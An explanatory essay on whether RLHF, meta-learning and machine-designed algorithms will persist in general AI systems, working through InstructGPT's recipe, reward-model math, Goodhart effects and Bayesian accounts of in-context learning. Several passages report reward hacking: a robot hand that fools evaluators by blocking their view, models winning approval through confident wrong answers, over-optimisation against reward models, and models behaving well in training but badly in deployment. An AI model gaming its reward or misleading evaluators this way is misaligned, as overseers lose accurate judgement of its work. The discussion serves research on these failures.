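# Whether RLHF, meta-learning and machine-designed algorithms will last in general AI systems

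## What the three methods are, and what it means for them to last

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), meta-learning and machine-designed algorithms are three methods for making AI systems. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. A machine-designed algorithm is a training rule or model component that comes from automated search, meta-learning or an AI system that does research, and that engineers then reuse as they would one of their own.

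RLHF, meta-learning and machine-designed algorithms all have some place in today's large language models, though some have a much larger one than others. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training gradually adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that its behaviour depends on. Post-training, which includes RLHF, is all the training after this first stage, and it aims to make the model useful and well behaved. It is an open question which of the three methods developers will still use in a general AI system, meaning one able to do most of the cognitive work that people do. The answer depends partly on evidence and partly on what counts as lasting, which is hard to settle without knowing how each method works.

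### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF predates the chatbots that made it famous. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on goals that a person can recognise but cannot easily write down. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the agent has done, and it is hard to define one for scrambling an egg using a robot's sensor readings. Demonstrations don't help when the robot's body is very different from a human's. So contractors watched pairs of video clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score, so the researchers fitted a reward model to the contractors' choices and used its scores instead. About an hour of human time was enough to teach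 simulated agents new behaviours, such as a backflip.

Language models have the same difficulty with goals. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, compares how two models continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, trained only to predict text, names George W. Bush but then goes on to list state governors, calendar facts and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has had full post-training, gives only his name and the dates of his two terms. People can immediately tell which answer is better, but nobody has a formula for what makes it better.

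*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard RLHF recipe, which OpenAI used to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. In the first of three steps, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This produced a starting model that at least responded to requests.

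In the second step the contractors ranked outputs instead of writing them. For each of some 33,000 prompts they put between four and nine outputs in order. Nine outputs contain 36 pairs, so a single ranking yields a good deal of preference data. The researchers then trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters on the pairs, with a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of output $A$ for prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

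$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the gap matters. A gap of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, so if people who see $A$ and $B$ choose $A$ 73% of the time, the gap settles at one point. The gap therefore reflects how reliably people prefer one option to the other, which is not quite the same as how much better that option is. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

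The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that a single score can represent someone's preferences only if they obey certain axioms, and that real preferences mostly do not. They drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one.

The third step is the reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the weights so as to raise this quantity:

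$$E_{x,y}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

$E$ means an average, in the first term over prompts $x$ and answers $y$ produced by the model in training. The score $r_\theta(x,y)$ comes from the reward model, whose weights are $\theta$. The model in training, with weights $\phi$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)$, and the starting model from the first step gives it the probability $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$. The number $\beta$, which Ouyang and colleagues set at 0.02, controls the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the last term, $D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$ is the text on which GPT-3 originally trained, and $\gamma$, set at 27.8, is the weight given to still predicting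 that text well.

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model gives each of them 1.65 times the probability that the starting model did. The logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, so the log ratio for the whole answer is about 100, and the penalty is two points of reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer an answer with a two-point advantage 88% of the time. So, roughly, the model can drift that far only if doing so gains it at least two points of reward. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards odd outputs that the reward model overrates. This is over-optimisation, in which the score goes up while the true quality goes down. The last term mixes in the original text because RLHF had made the model worse at several public tests of reading and translation, and this repaired most of the damage.

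Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took under 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. This matters for whether RLHF will last, because a developer would have saved little by leaving it out.

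The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A second group, whose judgements were not used in training, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. The first group's rate was not unusual, since labellers in the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed 72% of the time. In a side experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller did, with 72.4% accuracy for the labellers they had learned from and 69.6% for unfamiliar ones.

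That success is partly circular, because the people who judged the model were much like those who supplied its training data. The model learned the preferences of contractors living mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this openly and do not claim that these are the right people to ask.

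The two formulas don't require a human judge, and later recipes have used alternatives. AI feedback means preferences or scores from an AI model, often one that follows written principles. A rubric reward is a type of AI feedback in which the model scores an answer against a written list of criteria. Verifiable rewards replace the judge with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a program passes its tests. The RLHF Book dates the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", usually shortened to RLVR, to work on Tülu 3 in the autumn of 2024. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher, and on-policy distillation does this on text that the student produced. The student can learn its teacher's way of answering without a person comparing the student's answers.

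### Inner and outer loops

Meta-learning has a wider and vaguer meaning than RLHF. The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) first defines it as improving a learning algorithm over many episodes of learning, but concedes that this would include an engineer trying training settings at random and keeping the best. According to the survey, modern meta-learning differs because developers set an explicit objective for how well the system learns and train it on that objective. An inner loop learns one task, and an outer loop improves how the inner loop learns.

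Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, illustrate this with sine waves. Each task is to learn a single wave from a few points on it, and the waves differ in height and in where they start. The network is tiny, with two layers of 40 units. In the inner loop it takes one step towards fitting ten points of wave $i$:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

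The starting weights are $\theta$, the error on wave $i$ is $L_i$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The outer loop then changes the starting weights themselves, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

The method depends on the prime on the last $\theta$, which means that the outer loop measures the error after the inner step, on new points from the same waves. It therefore searches for starting weights from which one step of learning produces a good fit, regardless of how well they fit any wave before that step.

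Given five points from a new wave, the network recovered the curve within a few steps. Even when the points all lay in one half of the range, it could fill in the other half. It had learned that the curves were periodic. A second network, trained on the same kind of waves in the ordinary way, did badly. The right output for a given input differs from wave to wave, so the second network had no single curve to learn, and when adapted to five points it overfitted them.

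GPT-3 showed something similar, though nobody had written an outer objective of this sort for it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put examples of a task into the model's input and asked for the next case, without changing any of the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning and described it as the inner loop of a meta-learning process whose outer loop was the ordinary training on text. In a footnote, they left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training.

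Usage has not settled since. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, keeps the terms apart on the ground that in-context learning is a behaviour and meta-learning a way of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has the inner loop fit a model's parameters to one task while the outer loop tunes hyperparameters (the settings of the learning algorithm) over a set of tasks. On that account the inner loop changes weights, whereas in GPT-3's case it changes none. The disagreement is mostly verbal, but the distinction underneath it is a real one. Deliberate meta-learning has an objective that rewards performance after adaptation. In-context learning in a language model can arise when the only objective was to predict text. (Why it should arise is a question for theory.)

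Some cases fall in between. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) describes a network layer that keeps learning while it reads a single sequence. That learning is the inner loop, and ordinary training is the outer loop. Older schemes placed the outer loop one level above ordinary training, so they needed many whole datasets or tasks, and millions of those are hard to assemble. The 2024 design avoids this problem by placing the inner loop one level below ordinary training. The layer is deliberate meta-learning, but from the outside it looks like a new component in a familiar kind of model.

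### Two meanings of "learned algorithm"

Researchers often say that a network of this sort contains a learned algorithm. In one sense, this means a procedure that the network carries out in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing an input. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how reinforcement learning over a wide range of problems shapes the weights of a recurrent network until the network can itself learn, and it then continues to learn with its weights frozen. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that this inner procedure may update in an entirely different way from the outer algorithm that produced it, or have inductive biases that the outer algorithm lacks. The two can also learn at very different speeds. In the recurrent networks of *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019), the inner learning needed few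 examples and the outer learning needed a great many.

The other sense is an explicit rule that a machine found and that people can reuse elsewhere. In the doctoral thesis *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) aims for rules of this kind that transfer across a wide range of tasks, as human-made algorithms do. The rule may be a loss function, program code, or a learned optimizer, which is a neural network that does the work of an update rule. An update rule is the formula that turns error into a change in the weights, and engineers normally use one that people wrote, such as Adam. Kirsch observes that most meta-learning has produced learners that are fast on tasks close to those in training but have limited transfer to very different ones, and that such learners cannot fully replace human designs.

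One of Kirsch's own systems is hard to classify under either of the two senses. It learns new tasks entirely in its activations, without explicit gradients, but he intended it to be a general-purpose learning algorithm. A sensible test is whether engineers can move it to a new training job and rely on it there. If they can, it counts as a machine-designed algorithm. If it stays inside the one network that runs it, it is an ability of that network. Without some such test, people would mistake the success of in-context learning for evidence that machine-found training rules work.

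### Ways of lasting

Developers apply RLHF to a system during training, while meta-learning gives the system the ability to learn new tasks. Machine-designed algorithms are tools for building the system and may leave no visible trace in it, since an optimizer, for example, is not needed after training. Because the three serve different purposes, a single system could use all of them. Evidence of RLHF is found in training recipes, evidence of meta-learning in behaviour on new tasks, and evidence of machine-designed algorithms in the builders' code.

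One way for a method to last is for developers to keep using it as they do now. For RLHF, that means keeping all three steps, in which people compare outputs, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and reinforcement learning trains the system against the reward model's scores. A general AI system built without one of those steps would count against RLHF lasting in this sense if people judged the system no worse for the omission. A published recipe that doesn't mention human labellers would be weak evidence, since companies leave things out. Deliberate meta-learning would fail the same test if developers built general AI systems without any objective that measures performance after adaptation. Machine-designed algorithms would fail it if engineers had gone back to rules written by people.

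A method can also survive as part of another method, which is harder to rule out because its influence can pass from one model to the next. If a developer replaces all its labellers with an AI judge, it no longer uses RLHF in the strict sense. But if the judge was trained on human comparisons, those comparisons still indirectly shape the new model. The same is true of a student distilled from a teacher that was trained with RLHF. Evidence against this kind of survival would require removing the preference data all the way back, from the judge and the teacher as well as the model, and finding that nothing of value was lost. For a learned optimizer, the simpler equivalent is to train the model again with Adam and compare the results.

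The definition of RLHF needs a lower limit, or the claim that RLHF survives could never be false. People will always try a product and complain about it, but that is not RLHF. A reasonable minimum is that recorded human comparisons changed the weights of some model in the system's ancestry.

Finally, what a method was meant to produce may appear as a by-product of training with another aim. In-context learning is the obvious case, and every general AI system could have this ability even if developers stopped using deliberate meta-learning. Two findings would count against treating it as a by-product. Models whose developers never aimed at the ability might fail on tasks that their training text cannot have contained, which would suggest that they had been recognizing familiar tasks rather than learning new ones. Or the ability might reach a useful level only where developers add an explicit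 objective for it, which would make it a result of deliberate meta-learning.

The idea fits RLHF and machine-designed algorithms less well, but it could still apply. A model might learn from ordinary text what people like in an answer, without anyone collecting comparisons. If users kept preferring RLHF-trained models, that would be evidence against this. A general AI system might also invent better training rules while doing other work, though this would seem less likely if engineers kept trying its rules and going back to their own.

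## Theoretical arguments about human feedback

Four theoretical arguments are relevant to whether developers will keep training AI systems on human comparisons. The first supports some use of human judgement in any general AI system. The other three point to limits on what people can judge, how hard a developer can train against a learned score, and how much a system can learn from a comparison. All four have serious counterarguments, and the arguments often apply differently to RLHF as developers now practise it than to RLHF as one part of another method.

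### Goals that exist only in people's judgement

Christiano and colleagues developed their method for tasks whose goals are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". A simple formula for such a goal often produces an agent that scores well but does something nobody wanted, so the researchers inferred the goal from people's judgements instead. On a few test tasks, agents trained on human comparisons even beat agents trained on the true reward formula, perhaps because people gave credit for progress that the formula ignored.

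The argument is strongest for questions whose answers depend entirely on how people respond, such as whether a joke is funny or an explanation is clear to its reader. No matter how capable a system becomes, it cannot answer these questions without some information about people's responses, but comparisons are only one source of that information.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes several other ways to teach a model what people want. People can write down principles for an AI model to judge by. Developers can use human preferences to filter or label the pretraining text, so that the model behaves better from the start. They can also learn from users' behaviour, since a programmer who deletes suggested code reveals a preference without being asked. RLHF has roots in revealed preference theory,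 the part of economics that infers what people want from what they do.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists work in which a pretrained model supplied the objective for control tasks "without any human involvement". This is true of the training run, but people were involved earlier. As Casper and colleagues point out, a model that gives feedback has itself learned from human text, and people choose its instructions.

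Comparisons also lose information that other kinds of feedback would keep. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values action A at 1. The evaluator values action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merits in the rest and values it at 0. B averages 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores A about 0.4 points higher. A written sentence about B or numerical ratings would have avoided this mistake, although people find ratings harder to give and are less consistent with them.

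People can compare outputs even when they can't explain their preferences, and they can do so as soon as a new kind of output exists. Pretraining text only records past reactions. If tastes change, or if a general AI system produces work unlike anything people have written about, someone will have to collect new reactions, though these could come from users' behaviour.

The specification argument therefore gives little support to RLHF lasting in its present three-step form. It fits better with RLHF surviving inside another method, through an AI judge or a teacher. Even that isn't guaranteed, because principles and text could convey people's preferences without recorded human comparisons. The argument is just as compatible with the by-product case, in which a model learns what people like from ordinary text.

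### Work that people cannot judge

RLHF relies on a task being easier to judge than to do. A backflip is easier to judge than to do, but this is much less true of a long proof in a field the judge never studied. Casper and colleagues classify 13 problems with RLHF as tractable, meaning that better practice could fix them, and 10 as fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp.

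Two examples from Casper and colleagues show the difference between tractable and fundamental problems. In one experiment, people who saw only flat images tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable because developers can show evaluators more of the scene. In another experiment, evaluators with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors. Showing them more would not have helped, so Casper and colleagues treat the limits of human competence as fundamental. They also treat people's gullibility as fundamental, because training rewards approval and a model that sounds confident when it is wrong may win more of it.

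It is less clear how soon this would matter for a general AI system. By definition, such a system can do most of the cognitive work that people do, so somebody is competent to judge most of its work. The difficulty at that level is the cost of expert time. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two of Christiano's clips, whereas an expert might need days to compare two month-long engineering projects. Casper and colleagues count this trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental too. Spending more can improve the feedback unless the work is beyond anyone's competence to judge.

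Several of the ten fundamental problems also give developers no reason to leave RLHF, because the alternatives share them. A single score cannot represent people who disagree, but Casper and colleagues concede that this is a limitation of AI alignment in general. A model trained with verifiable rewards could also behave well in training and badly in deployment. The limits on evaluation are more specific to human judges. A proof checker can handle proofs too long for any person to read, and a confident tone doesn't affect its result. Where such checks exist, developers have good reason to prefer them to human feedback.

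Proposals for improving human feedback usually involve helping the person who judges the output. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that people can follow an objection they would never have found themselves. A simpler method has an AI critic list an output's faults before the person scores it. Decomposition splits a task into parts small enough to check. In a recursive version, people first train AI models on easy tasks and then use them to help judge harder ones.

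All of these methods could fail. Debate works only if true claims are easier to defend to the judge than false ones. A critic may have the same blind spots as the model it criticises, and checking parts separately can miss a fault in how they fit together. Casper and colleagues object more generally that somebody must first make sure the assistant is trustworthy, and if this takes another assistant, the same problem arises again. They also cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases, though disagreement alone does not show who was wrong. Theoretical arguments cannot establish how often assistance works, and researchers have begun to test it.

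If AI assistance fails to help people evaluate outputs, RLHF will probably remain in use for work that people can judge, but not for the hardest work. If it succeeds, a person will still make the final judgment, but only after AI systems have debated or critiqued the output. Either outcome threatens RLHF in its present form. It seems more likely to survive as part of another method, because developers could train the critics and debaters partly on earlier human comparisons.

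### Training against an imperfect score

Even when the judges are competent, a reward model predicts their choices imperfectly. How much this matters depends on what the errors look like.

Suppose an output's proxy score $U$ is its true quality $V$ plus an error $X$, where $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. The winner's expected score is therefore 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is real:

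$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

The winner's expected true quality is about 1.77, while a perfect score would have found an output at 2.51.

The developer overestimates the winner by a factor of two but still does much better than with a random output, whose expected quality is 0. Searching more outputs raises expected quality further. The best of 10,000 has an expected score of 5.45 and an expected quality of 2.72. This is not over-optimisation in the strict sense, because true quality never falls. Larger errors reduce the gain without removing it. If the errors have three times the spread, the best of 100 still has an expected quality of about 0.79.

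The gain can disappear when extreme errors are more common, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) Their result concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

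An output's score can be treated as its quality plus an error. If both follow a standard normal distribution, a score of 10 is some 70 billion times as likely to come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5 as from a quality of 0 and an error of 10, so a very high score usually indicates high quality. If the error instead exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for any $x$ above 1, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 outputs, while a quality above 5 together with an error above 5 occurs about twice in a billion. Nearly every output with a score of 10 then has ordinary quality and a very large error. Kwa and colleagues show that if quality is independent of the error and has a much lighter tail, the average quality of outputs above a cut-off returns to the average of all outputs as the cut-off rises, so very strong selection ends up no better than no selection.

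The drift penalty in RLHF looks like protection against this. On average it charges the model in proportion to the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence between its new probabilities $\pi$ and the starting model's $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Each term in the divergence is weighted by how often the new model produces the output, so an output can become vastly more common while adding little to the divergence, as long as it stays fairly rare. With the heavy-tailed errors above, the starting model produces an error over 1,000 once in a billion outputs. Raising this to one in a hundred lifts the average score by about 15 points, with a divergence of about 0.15. At InstructGPT's setting of 0.02 for $\beta$, the penalty would be 0.003 points. More extreme errors need even less divergence. Errors over a million, produced once in 100,000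 outputs, would add the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003. True quality doesn't improve in either case.

When errors are light-tailed, the penalty does work, in that a small divergence permits only a small gain in score. If the errors are also independent of quality, the penalty has little to protect against. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected quality of the best policy then rises without limit as the penalty shrinks, provided quality is light-tailed and has no upper bound.

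Real reward models seem closer to the light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text with extremely high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points for a divergence of over 13. This is fairly reassuring, although they could search only a tiny part of the possible text. Even with heavy tails, training might never find the policies that their proof describes. Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out the worst case but can distort the goal. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for an even larger one.

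Yet researchers have measured over-optimisation in reward models, which light-tailed, independent errors would not produce. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the quality of the output. In their example, outputs within one standard deviation of average quality receive errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all other outputs are scored exactly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but a score above 6 is over a million times as likely to come from one of these average outputs as from one whose quality is above 6. Selecting hard for high scores therefore yields mediocre outputs again. The drift penalty limits how far a model can move towards such outputs, but it applies equally to changes that people would like and changes that only raise the reward model's score.

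Fresh human comparisons can correct a reward model's errors, at least where people judge well. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting them throughout training stopped agents from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Over-optimisation therefore threatens the present form of RLHF mainly when a developer fits a reward model once and then trains hard against it. Moving to AI feedback or rubric rewards does not remove the problem, because those scores have errors too. This gives some support to the view that RLHF will survive inside another method, with occasional human comparisons used to correct an AI judge. Over-optimisation largely does not affect the by-product case.

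### How much a comparison can teach

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. The real figure is lower because people make mistakes. Suppose each pair has a right answer, equally likely to be either output, and every labeller finds it with the same probability. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would then mean each was right about 84% of the time, and a comparison would convey about 0.36 bits. A full ranking of nine outputs carries at most 18.5 bits, so the roughly 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT's reward model contained no more than about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes.

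Learning to predict text provides far more information. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has already learned a lot can guess much of what comes next, so Ord puts the new information at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a check, he assumes GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. Dividing the bits by the tokens again gives about 3 bits per token.

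In reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic check, a model may write over 10,000 tokens before receiving a pass-or-fail result. That result carries at most one bit of information, so the model learns at most 0.0001 bits per token, or a millionth of a bit per token if the task takes a million tokens. The result carries a full bit only when the model succeeds about half the time, because a more predictable result carries less information.

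Ord's figures are for verifiable rewards, and RLHF on short answers yields more information per token. Comparing two 200-token answers yields up to one bit per 400 tokens, about 1,200 times less than next-token prediction would yield at 3 bits per token. At that rate, prediction on about 200,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, would provide as much information as all of InstructGPT's rankings. The gap would widen if people had to compare much longer pieces of work.

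Ord calls these figures ceilings, but he notes that partial scores could raise them and that some bits are worth more than others. He suspects that the shortage will lead models to improve on the tasks they train on and gain little elsewhere, which would matter a good deal for a general AI system. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reasoning models need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when they answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

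The main difficulty for Ord's argument is that reinforcement learning works so well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay whose author calls it speculative, notes that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten training steps. It suggests this is because the reward carries only information about whether an answer succeeds, while most of what a model learns from predicting a token is unrelated to that. A few bits of this information are enough when the model is already close to the right behaviour, but would not be enough to teach it English from scratch.

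Another common reply is that reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing knowledge. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) confirm this but reject the usual explanation, which is that the updates are sparse, changing few weights. They trained copies of a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, and others by imitating answers from an outside source. At equal performance on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the others lost many of theirs. The updates looked sparse only because the usual number format rounds away very small changes. In a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical.

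The KL divergence from the original model on the new task predicted forgetting, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence low because the model learns from its own outputs. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half the time, correctly in its usual wording 40% of the time, and correctly in an odd wording 10% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves the two wordings at 80% and 20%, a divergence of 0.69. Imitating outside answers that all use the odd wording gives the same accuracy but a divergence of 2.30.

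Imitation can also keep a model close to the original. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when they chose the target answers to minimise the divergence. Imitating the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. These were small models with automatic rewards, so the results don't directly test RLHF. But RLHF also trains a model on its own outputs, so the same reasoning should apply.

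The information argument is a serious objection to any plan in which human comparisons supply most of a general AI system's abilities. It is a much weaker objection to RLHF as now used, as a short final stage on a model that has already learned a great deal. It also suggests that comparisons are easy to replace. A written principle of 100 tokens, at 3 bits each, could hold as much information as several hundred comparisons, and distillation can transfer a teacher model's behaviour token by token. This favours the case in which RLHF survives inside another method. The argument also supports the by-product case, because if a few hundred thousand bits are enough to make a model much more pleasing to people, it had probably learned most of what they like from ordinary text.

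## Theoretical arguments about meta-learning and machine-designed algorithms

Ordinary text may teach a model much of what people like in an answer without anyone collecting comparisons. A similar argument for meta-learning is stronger because part of it is a mathematical proof. Under certain assumptions, a model with memory, trained on sequences from many different sources, will learn how to learn, even if nobody intended it to. No such proof exists for machine-designed algorithms, and the case for them rests on the history of AI and on what a search for better rules would require.

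### How learning to predict becomes learning to learn

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe a simple training loop. Each round clears the model's memory, picks a task $\theta$ at random with probability $P(\theta)$, generates a sequence from that task and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's log loss. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever came next. The model sees only the sequence, never the name of the task behind it. From its point of view, the next symbol $x_t$ follows the earlier symbols $x_{<t}$ with probability

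$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

Each task implies a forecast, and each forecast is weighted by the probability of its task given the sequence so far. This is Bayesian prediction, where the prior $P(\theta)$ is the probability of each task before any data arrived.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) write any predictor's average loss as the Bayesian predictor's loss plus a KL divergence, which is zero only when the two predictors agree. A predictor trained to the lowest possible loss must therefore behave like the Bayesian one, adapting to each new task through its memory alone, with its weights fixed.

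Suppose each task is a coin with its own chance of heads, and every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The model sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. To find the best prediction for the next toss, weight each possible coin by how likely it was to produce that record:

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^7 (1-\theta)^3 \, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^7 (1-\theta)^3 \, d\theta} = \frac{7+1}{10+2} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.67$$

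The general rule for the probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). Its prediction is a little closer to one half than the observed frequency of 0.7, because one half is the average for the coins in training. The difference matters most after only a few tosses. If the first toss lands heads, the Bayesian rule gives tails a probability of one third. A model that copied the observed frequency would give tails a probability of zero, and its log loss would be infinite if tails came next.

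Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses without giving it this rule. A program that counts heads and tails reaches the same state after heads-tails as after tails-heads, so its states form a grid. The network's memory states formed a very similar grid. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to tasks where an agent chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like the Bayesian ones, and each kind could approximately simulate the other's internal workings. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can also make nearly Bayesian predictions. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that the squared difference between a transformer's predictions and the exact Bayesian answers was below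 0.01 on 1,000 synthetic test prompts.

In ordinary text, as in the coin example, earlier parts help to predict later ones, which is the property the argument depends on. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that some kind of in-context learning will arise from any sequences with this property. One of its examples is a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big", where a reader has to use the rest of the sentence to work out what "it" is. A list of English words with their French translations has the same structure on a larger scale. Text is full of such dependencies, so training a model to predict text already rewards it for learning from what it has just read.

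Meta-learning doesn't strictly require separate tasks. Ortega and colleagues point out that a learner with a finite memory, reading one endless stream, must repeatedly return to some memory state. The stretches between these returns work like sequences from different tasks.

### Where the proof stops

The network must be able to represent the Bayesian predictor, and training must find it, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The network also needs enough memory. Coin tosses require little, because ten tosses have 1,024 possible records but the network only needs to track the number of heads, which has 11 possible values. When a task has no such shortcut, the number of cases the network must tell apart grows exponentially with sequence length. The proof covers only tasks from the training distribution and sequences no longer than those in training. Outside those limits,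 performance depends on how well the network generalises.

Large language models probably violate several of these assumptions, and some evidence suggests that they are not Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a requirement known as the martingale property, which applies when the order of the data doesn't matter. In the coin example, the model predicts heads with probability 8/12. If the next toss is heads, the prediction will rise to 9/13, and if it is tails, it will fall to 8/13. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to

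$$\frac{8}{12}\cdot\frac{9}{13} + \frac{4}{12}\cdot\frac{8}{13} = \frac{104}{156} = \frac{8}{12}$$

so the model does not expect its own prediction to drift. In three experiments, Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property and that their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

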